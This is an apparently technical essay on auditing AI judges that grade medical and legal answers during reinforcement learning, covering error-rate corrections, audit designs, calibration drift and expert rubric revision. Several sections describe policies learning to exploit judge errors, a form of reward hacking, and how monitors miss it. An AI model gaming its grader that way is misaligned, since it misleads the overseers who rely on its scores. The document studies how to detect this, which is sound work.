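Tuning cannot make up for a weak correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use today's best model to grade its successor. However, a judge given a doctor's rubric or a professor's solution may be more accurate than the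 model it grades, in which case the limit need not apply.

Dorner and colleagues also showed that a high agreement rate does not guarantee an accurate pass rate. With 80% agreement, a judge's pass rate can be off by as much as 20 points in either direction, depending on whether its mistakes cancel out. The weaker judge above agrees with the experts on 80% of answers and is off by 12 points. A developer using only the judge's scores to rank two models that differ by 2 points would need agreement above 99%.

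### Correcting with known error rates

An older method comes from medical screening. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, provided that the test's error rates are known. For a judge, the corrected share of good answers is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers the judge passes. The denominator is J, the same quantity that decides whether GRPO training goes forward or backward.

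The false-positive rate in the formula is the share of *bad* answers that the judge passes, which in the table is 32 out of 64, or 50%. The true-positive rate is the share of good answers that it passes, which is 128 out of 136, or 94%. The formula then gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.94 − 0.50), which is the correct 68%. The judge wrongly passed 16% of all answers and wrongly failed 4%. Someone who used those figures as the error rates would calculate (0.80 − 0.16) / (0.96 − 0.16) = 80% and conclude that the judge needed no correction. They would also calculate J as 0.80 instead of 0.44. A report that "the judge made errors on 16% of answers" could mean either quantity, so it should include the denominator.

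*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges and derives its margin of error. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies every uncertainty. In the example, the margin is 10.9 points with the weaker judge and 4.1 with the better one, both wider than PPI's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples when the grades are pass or fail and the audits are random.

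Lee and colleagues also calculated when their correction beats using the same experts without a judge. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time on each, even with unlimited machine grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

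The correction is also sensitive to small changes in the calibration results when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs labeled for calibration, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. If the model had called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be about 2.2%. One more mistake among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have lowered it to 0.9%.

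Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen method stays unbiased when the calibration sample and the full set have different shares of good answers, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both, whereas PPI becomes biased. A developer could therefore add extra bad answers to the calibration set to measure the false-positive rate more precisely. But those answers must contain the mistakes the policy actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a judge can be very good at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own policy tends to make, so planted mistakes or another model's mistakes could give a misleading rate.

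### Choosing which answers to audit

Random sampling is the simplest design, but it can use most of the experts' time on answers whose grades nobody doubts. Suppose a second judge grades the same 10,000 answers and disagrees with the first on 1,000. If experts read every answer, they would overturn the first judge's verdict on half of the disputed answers and 4% of the others, or 8.6% overall. The table compares ways to allocate 200 expert audits.

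| Design | Disputed answers audited | Other answers audited | Errors found | Margin for the 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 20 | about 180 | 17 | 3.9 points |
| Stratified in proportion | 20 | 180 | 17 | 3.4 points |
| Half and half | 100 | 100 | 54 | 3.6 points |
| Stratified for precision | 44 | 156 | 28 | 3.1 points |
| Disputed only | 200 | 0 | 100 | no estimate |

Checking the answers on which the judges disagree is the best way to find errors to fix, but a poor way to estimate the total, because 360 of the 860 errors are in answers on which the judges agree. The 50 disputed MedCalc-Bench cases have the same limitation. The most precise design samples disputed answers at about twice the rate of simple random sampling, but still spends most of the review on undisputed answers.

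Any design that favors some answers needs weights to undo the favor. If an answer had a probability $\pi_j$ of being audited, its difference counts $1/\pi_j$ times:

$$\text{correction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{audited}} \frac{Y_j - f_j}{\pi_j}$$

In the half-and-half design, each disputed answer stands for 10 answers and each of the others stands for 90. The 50 disputed errors and 4 others then give the correct total of 500 + 360 = 860. Without the weights, 54 errors in 200 audits would suggest an error rate of 27%. The developer must therefore record each answer's probability of selection when drawing the sample, and every answer must have some chance of being selected.

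The gains in the table also require knowing roughly where the errors are. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for PPI estimates of an average, auditing uncertain answers more often is eventually no better than auditing at a fixed rate. A safer reason to divide the answers into groups is to measure the grader's error in each one. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, expect their stratified version of PPI to help most when the grader's accuracy varies between groups. In the invented drug-dose data, where the grader was unreliable for patients with kidney disease, 200 random audits would include only about 20 of those patients. Auditing 100 answers from each group would allow a separate correction for each. Li found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline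 in quality in a single topic, while one that tracked topics separately did.

A checker that misjudges one answer to a question will often misjudge the other answers in the same GRPO group. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures across eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, auditing all eight answers to 25 questions gives about as much information as auditing 42 unrelated answers. Experts should generally read one answer to each of 200 questions instead.

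### Ruling out rare failures

A margin of 3 points is useless for a mistake that happens once in 500 answers and could kill somebody. If a failure occurs at rate $r$, the chance that $n$ random audits contain none is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an expert audits 300 answers and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. At two minutes per answer, that takes ten hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits with no failures, or 100 hours. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the expert would need about 470 audits in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

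The limit applies only to the kinds of answers in the sample. Three hundred random medical answers might include none about methotrexate, and would then provide no evidence about how the policy doses it. The limit also assumes that experts notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, the limit for 300 clean audits is about 1.25%.

The ordinary PPI margin is misleading when experts agree with the judge on all 200 audits. The estimated variance of the difference is then zero, so the margin in the weaker judge's example would be only 0.8 points, although experts could still disagree with up to 1.5% of all the judge's verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes tests that combine expert and machine grades to check whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. But if 1% of answers are dangerous, 300 random audits will include only about three dangerous ones, far too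 few to estimate how often the judge passes them. Having experts read every answer the judge flags doesn't solve this, because they would still need to audit about 300 unflagged answers and find none dangerous to bring the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers among them down to 1%.

### When the expert verdicts are unreliable

All these formulas treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. In the study of medical answers with missing information, one clinician was much stricter than the other. If either had audited 200 answers alone, the margin of about 6 points would have reflected only how precisely the audit measured that clinician's standard. Having the same clinician audit more answers would shrink the margin, but other clinicians would be no more likely to share that standard.

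Assigning answers to experts at random at least makes the estimate an average over the panel. A second expert should also grade some of the answers, so that the developer can report how often the experts disagree alongside the margin of error. Experts' random mistakes don't fully average out. If 68% of answers are good and experts misjudge 10% of both good and bad answers, they will pass about 64%.

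Showing experts the machine's grade first does more damage because it makes the results look better. Suppose experts who see the weaker judge's grade leave half of its mistakes uncorrected. They now reverse its pass on 8% of all answers and its fail on 2%, so the corrected rate is 74% with a margin of 4.4 points. The true rate of 68% is outside that range, yet the judge appears more accurate and the estimate more precise. This is why Ye and colleagues usually hid the labels from their physicians.

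### Why a calibration expires

Suppose the developer measures the weaker judge's error carefully, trains the policy against it, and then finds that the judge passes 90% of the policy's answers instead of 80%. The policy may have improved, so that 90% of its answers are good, while the judge's error rates stayed the same. Or 68% may still be good, and the policy has learned to make mistakes the judge doesn't catch, so that 80% of bad answers now pass instead of 50%. The pass rate would be about 90% in both cases. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would therefore estimate that about 90% of answers are good in either case, and the old PPI correction would estimate about 78%. The judge's grades alone can't distinguish the two cases, so experts have to read some of the new answers.

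The judge's error rates will probably change. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. As the answering model got stronger, judges caught a much smaller share of its errors, while the share of correct answers they passed rose only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of errors caught fell from 68% to 17% in one case. These comparisons are between different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much static tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

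Reusing one model's calibration for another can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one of the biology comparisons, a shared calibration produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model, which takes some of the expert time that sharing was supposed to save.

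A judge calibrated once can stay calibrated through a training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a judge on 1,024 labeled mathematics answers from other models, then trained a small policy against it for 100 steps. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the probability the judge assigned to an answer being correct differed from the actual share correct by an average of 7.4 points, and the gap between reward and accuracy stayed stable. But the policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%, so the judge may not have graded very different answers. When they trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, assigning an average probability of 28% when 17% of the answers were correct.

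In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose testing an old calibration on a small fresh sample from each new model. If the average remaining error differs clearly from zero, the developer either recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score. In their experiment, which used GPT-5 in place of experts, the calibration passed for three other models and failed for one built to be unhelpful, whose scores were off by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. A failure that large is easy to detect, but smaller changes need larger samples. With the weaker judge's level of disagreement, 50 audits have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 17 points in its bias, even if the old bias were known exactly. Detecting a 5-point change with the same probability would take about 580 audits.

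The judge can change too, for instance when its provider updates the model. To detect this, Li has the judge regrade a fixed set of expert-graded answers from time to time. The answers never change, so a shift in the grades must come from the judge. This method detected an unannounced change of model version in all 60 test runs. The statistical test has to allow for repeated checking, because an ordinary 5% significance test, rerun after every new grade, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Detecting new ways the policy has found to fool the judge still requires audits of the policy's current answers, which the fixed set doesn't include.

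Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of criteria that the training judge wrongly credits, using a stronger model from another company as the reference. If doctors instead graded 200 answers every 20 steps in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, they would grade 104,000 answers in total. At one minute each, this would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one doctor, compared with 44 working years to grade every answer.

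## Using expert audits to correct rewards during training

Measuring a judge's error doesn't improve the policy until somebody changes the reward. Suppose a doctor's audit shows that the judge passes answers that recommend the standard dose for patients with kidney disease. The developer can have experts grade such answers in future, correct the judge's training labels, add a grading criterion, make the error void the whole score, or stop the training run. Researchers have studied versions of each remedy, but often with a model or stored labels from crowd workers in place of the experts.

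### Sending doubtful answers to experts

In the simplest design, the judge gives a confidence score with each verdict, and an expert grades the answers for which its confidence is low. The expert's grade replaces the judge's in the reward. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) shows how to choose which of a judge's verdicts to accept so that they provably agree with people's at a rate the user sets. This guarantee applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so at 90% agreement the judge could still be wrong on every answer about kidney patients if those were less than a tenth of the answers with accepted verdicts.

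*Hybrid Preferences* (2024), an early project by Lester Miranda and colleagues, trained a model to predict which mix of human and machine labels would produce the best reward model. Reward models trained on the chosen mix did better than those trained on either kind of label alone. The prompts were general, not clinical or legal cases.

Experts can also fall behind. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), their capacity is limited, so the downside of sending them another case depends on how busy they already are. During training, a delayed verdict is more useful for correcting the judge than for scoring the answer it concerns. The system gets verdicts only on the cases it sends to experts, so if it never sends confident answers, it can't detect errors among them.

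### Correcting labels and retraining the reward model

An expert's correction goes further if a reward model can learn from it and apply it to similar answers. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a cycle around this idea:

1. A general-purpose model picks the better answer in every pair, and a reward model trains on those choices.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. Where it clearly agrees with a label, the method keeps the label. Where it strongly disagrees, the method flips the label without asking anyone.
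3. People label the next most suspicious pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the more trustworthy machine labels and on the human ones, each counted four times. The cycle then repeats.

On comparisons of an AI assistant's replies, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labeled 6% of the data. On summaries of online posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labeled 7%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. A policy trained on the corrected assistant data beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure was 52.5% when the human labels were placed at random and 55.7% when all the labels were human.

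When Xu and colleagues stopped giving human labels extra weight and stopped leaving out doubtful machine labels, five rounds of corrections alone raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. A developer who only corrects the labels that experts check can therefore expect little improvement, because the uncorrected errors outnumber the corrected ones.

The study used stored labels from two public datasets in place of human annotators, so no expert took part. Xu and colleagues had first flipped 20% to 25% of those labels where a reward model disagreed with them, which might make the original labels unusually easy for another reward model to recover. The automatic flips in step 2 would also be risky in medicine, because a reward model trained mostly on ordinary patients can wrongly flag a correct label for a rare exception, such as a reduced dose in kidney disease.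 Labeling 6% of 161,000 pairs, or about 9,700, would take a doctor 320 hours at two minutes each.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to mark each step of a medical argument as right or wrong. Language models created the training data by inserting errors into sound arguments, such as a skipped safety check or an invented test result, and a program checked which steps had changed. Then 86 hospital physicians reviewed the labels, and a second physician checked nearly every record. The table compares reward models trained with and without this review, averaged over three runs.

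| Training labels | Wrong steps detected | Sound arguments with a false alarm | First error found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With physician review | 76.7% | 2.1% | 88.3% |
| Without it | 70.1% | 5.6% | 88.5% |

The review raised detection by 6.6 points and cut false alarms by 3.5 points, but did not help the model find the first error. This may be because a program can locate an inserted mistake, but a physician can also see which later steps depend on it. However, the test labels went through the same review, so the model may have partly learned the reviewers' conventions.

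Detection also depends on which errors the training examples contain. In the main run, the reviewed model still caught only 53% of skipped prerequisites and 69% of missing safety checks. Keeping the training examples with missing safety checks, rather than replacing them with an equal number of similar examples without that error, raised its detection by 20 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues did not use the reward model to train a policy. When they used it to pick the best of 64 answers, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six tests. Weighting the vote by the model's scores improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Physician review produced a better checker of steps, but the checker's value as a training reward is still unknown.

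### Revising the rubric

If the reward comes from a rubric, an expert can change the criteria instead of the labels. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, gave a mathematical reason for doing this during training. Let $g_U$ be the average update under the full set of criteria that matter, and $g_R$ the update under the current rubric. Then

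$$\|g_U-g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}}|w_j|$$

Each missing criterion can change an answer's reward by at most its weight, so the total error in the reward can't exceed the sum of the missing weights. Multiplying that sum by the square-root term, which measures how strongly the policy's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, gives an upper limit on the error in the update. One missing 10-point criterion can therefore distort the update as much as ten missing 1-point criteria. The actual error may be smaller, and the limit holds only if the judge applies the existing criteria correctly.

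In one method, before each update, a model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. On held-out science and mathematics questions with expert-written criteria, a policy trained on model-written rubrics scored 37.1%, one trained on experts' rubrics scored 39.2%, and one trained on experts' rubrics plus the new criteria scored 41.5%. Experts wrote the starting rubrics, but a model made all the revisions and another model graded the results.

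The model could add only criteria based on one of the two answers, so if the policy never asks whether the sore knee is swollen, comparing its answers will not reveal the omission. A model can propose criteria that neither answer meets, as in an emergency case that Tkachenko and colleagues describe, but the additions can do harm. In that case, a physician's rubric was needed to tell which changes helped. Across eight answers, the correlation with that rubric's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after the additions, then rose to 0.93 after the model removed criteria that, among other faults, rewarded hedging.

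Lyu and colleagues tested whether physicians' edits to model-written rubrics help in training. The unedited rubrics gave strong gains, and the edited ones did better, with some of the largest differences on HealthBench. General principles drawn from the edits worked about as well as the edited rubrics. A model then used these principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions, which improved results further without physicians editing each one.

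The training evidence on corrections thus includes two studies with physicians and two with substitutes:

| Study | Who made the corrections | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 86 physicians | 6.6 points in wrong steps detected |
| Lyu and colleagues | 111 physicians | Better scores than unedited drafts |
| Xu and colleagues | Stored crowd labels, partly changed by a reward model | 14.9 points in reward-model accuracy |
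| Rezaei and colleagues | A language model | 2.3 points on experts' criteria |

The largest figure comes from a study without experts, but the gains measure different things and can't be ranked.

A correction also has to fix the right part of the reward. In *APTER* (2026), experts sort their disagreements with the judge into real failures by the policy, mistakes by the judge, faults in one question's rubric, and faults in the general criteria behind many rubrics. Suppose the judge passes an answer about knee pain, but a doctor rejects it because it doesn't ask about swelling. If the rubric already requires that question, the judge needs correcting. If it doesn't, the rubric needs a new criterion, and if no rubric about joint pain mentions bleeding, the general criteria need to cover it. The general criteria stay fixed within a training run, which keeps the run's scores comparable but means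 gaps in the criteria can't be fixed until the next run.

Cheaper reviews can also miss problems. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each proposed criterion and suggest changes to its wording. A criterion needs two votes to be kept, so one covering a danger that only one specialist recognizes could be dropped. *MERCI Cards* (2026) recommends recording whether low agreement among reviewers reflects vague wording or a real dispute, since only vague wording calls for rewriting.

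In *FaithMed* (2026), a program removes criteria that answers almost always meet or almost always fail, and one medical expert makes the final edits. This saves time, but the program could remove a criterion like "does not advise daily methotrexate", which nearly every answer meets. The expert would then have to notice that it was missing to restore it.

### Conditions that void a score

A large negative weight may not be enough for errors that should outweigh everything else in an answer. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected rubrics for Chinese legal questions in which lawyers could give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Suppose an answer earns 60 of 70 possible points but loses 10 for missing a filing deadline. It still scores 71%, but would score zero if a lawyer made the missed deadline a voiding condition.

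A condition can also void part of a score. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another set of Chinese legal tasks, gave credit for reasoning only if its steps followed a correct logical order. This condition lowered leading models' reasoning scores by roughly 6% to 8%. It has to accept every defensible order, or it will penalize students like Anna for taking another route.

There is little evidence on how such conditions affect training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rewriting the groups of criteria and adding failure clauses raised appropriateness by only about 2 points over grouping alone, and experts did not write the clauses.

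Under GRPO, if every answer in a group triggers the condition, all of them score zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Subtracting a large penalty instead, as *ResidencyRL* does, preserves the differences between answers, but training then reinforces whichever dangerous answer otherwise scores highest. Neither method can teach the policy to mention a deadline it never mentions, so an expert would have to supply a corrected answer for it to imitate.

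### Pausing a run

Experts can also help a developer decide when to pause training. At chosen points, they compare the policy's current answers with earlier ones, without seeing the rewards or the rubric. If the reward has risen but the experts prefer the earlier answers, the developer pauses, returns to the version that produced them, and looks for the fault.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 of 450 and later fell by 1.6 points. Stopping at the peak would have given a better model with less than half the training. But a model graded the answers, and experts would have struggled to detect such a small decline. If scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, experts would need to grade about 2,450 separate answers at each of the two checkpoints being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

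A large reversal is much easier to detect. If doctors had preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge as often as the judges without a rubric did (78.4% of the time), about 22 comparisons would have given an 80% chance of detecting the reversal. A few expert comparisons at widely spaced checkpoints therefore seem worthwhile, even though they can't pinpoint the best step to stop training.

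### What agreement among machines hides

Sending experts the answers on which judges disagree works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The published percentages imply these counts:

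| Judges' votes | Pairs | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 681 | 251 (37%) |
| Unanimous | 319 | 29 (9%) |

Errors were four times as common where the judges disagreed, so disagreement is a useful guide to which cases people should check. But a developer who sent people every such case would have them read two-thirds of the data and still miss 29 errors, on which all nine judges gave the same wrong label. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs in total, but on the other 22 they gave different wrong labels, so people would have caught those errors.

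More judges wouldn't help much. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the judges carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. Here $\phi$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. These were everyday sentences, older models and pairs on which people themselves often disagreed, so the figures won't carry over directly to medicine or law.

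Judges that share a rubric also share its omissions. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that a judge can't apply a criterion the rubric doesn't contain. If the rubric omits swelling, every judge can correctly report that answer A meets all the criteria, and nothing will look doubtful. *ConRub-Med* (2026) uses agreement between models to build the rubric itself, which protects against one model's unusual criteria but can't supply a criterion that all the models omit.

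Some projects let models overrule experts. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it. They dropped the 1,600 candidates, out of about 15,000, whose corrections failed this test. Some of those corrections were probably mistakes, since physicians working independently agreed at a kappa of only 0.69. Others may have concerned errors that the models couldn't detect.

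Chen and colleagues flagged lawyers' rubrics that failed to rank three models in order of size or that barely separated the models' answers. An AI tool proposed repairs and lawyers approved them, but questions that still barely separated the models were removed. A vague rubric would fail this test, but so would a good rubric for a question that all three models get wrong for the same reason.

For these reasons, experts should choose some answers at random and read them whatever the machines' verdicts are.

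### Spending 200 expert hours

Expert-written rubrics are slow and expensive to produce. Shi and colleagues report an average of three hours for each of their 850 questions, though that includes more than writing the rubric. Chen and colleagues paid three experts $44 to $74 each per question. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question, which is about 80 times what Lyu and colleagues paid physicians per question to compare answers and edit a model's draft.

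Suppose a developer training a legal policy has 200 hours of lawyers' time, and each audit takes 15 minutes. Three judges grade 10,000 answers and disagree on 2,000. Lawyers would overturn the majority verdict on 30% of the disputed answers and 5% of the rest, so there are 600 errors among the disputed answers and 400 among the others. These numbers are invented, apart from the three hours per rubric.

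| Use of the 200 hours | Rubrics written | Random audits | Disputed answers read | Errors found where judges disagreed | Errors found where all agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on rubrics | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All on random audits | 0 | 800 | 0 | 48 | 32 |
| All on disputed answers | 0 | 0 | 800 | 240 | 0 |
| 90 on rubrics, 50 on random audits, 60 on disputes | 30 | 200 | 240 | 84 | 8 |

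Spending everything on rubrics produces good criteria for 66 questions, and a judge can apply them to every later answer to those questions. But no lawyer reads the answers, so nobody notices when the judge misapplies the criteria or when an answer contains a mistake the rubrics' writers did not foresee.

Random audits can find any kind of error, including a new trick the policy has learned, but a sample of 800 answers has a 45% chance of containing no examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

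Auditing only the answers on which the judges disagree finds three times as many errors as random auditing. But it misses all 400 errors in the answers on which they agree, and gives the developer no reason to suspect those errors exist.

Under the mixed plan, lawyers find only eight of those 400 errors, but eight can be enough to reveal a pattern. Suppose half of the 400 involve a repealed statute that all three judges take for current law. This is realistic, since Shi and colleagues found that five of the six leading models they examined for errors cited outdated or repealed statutes. The 200 random audits would include about four such answers, with only a 2% chance of including none. Once a lawyer recognizes the problem, a program can check the date of every cited statute. That would fix about 200 errors in this batch, nearly as many as the lawyers would correct by spending all 200 hours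 on disputes. It would also catch the same error in later answers.

The random sample also has to cover each kind of task. In Shi and colleagues' pilot study, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with lawyers' at 0.81 for case analysis but 0.47 for client consultations. Lawyers who audited only case analyses would have greatly overestimated how well its scores matched lawyers' scores.

The 90 hours for rubrics are the easiest part of the mixed plan to improve. Thirty questions are a small part of most training sets, so the lawyers could instead write criteria that apply to many questions, as Yang and colleagues did for medicine in *Health-SCORE*. They should probably do some random audits first to find out which criteria are missing. They also need to save some audits for later in the run, when the policy may be making different mistakes. Dividing the 200 random audits equally among five checkpoints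 leaves 40 for each, which gives a 55% chance of finding the repealed statute at the first checkpoint.
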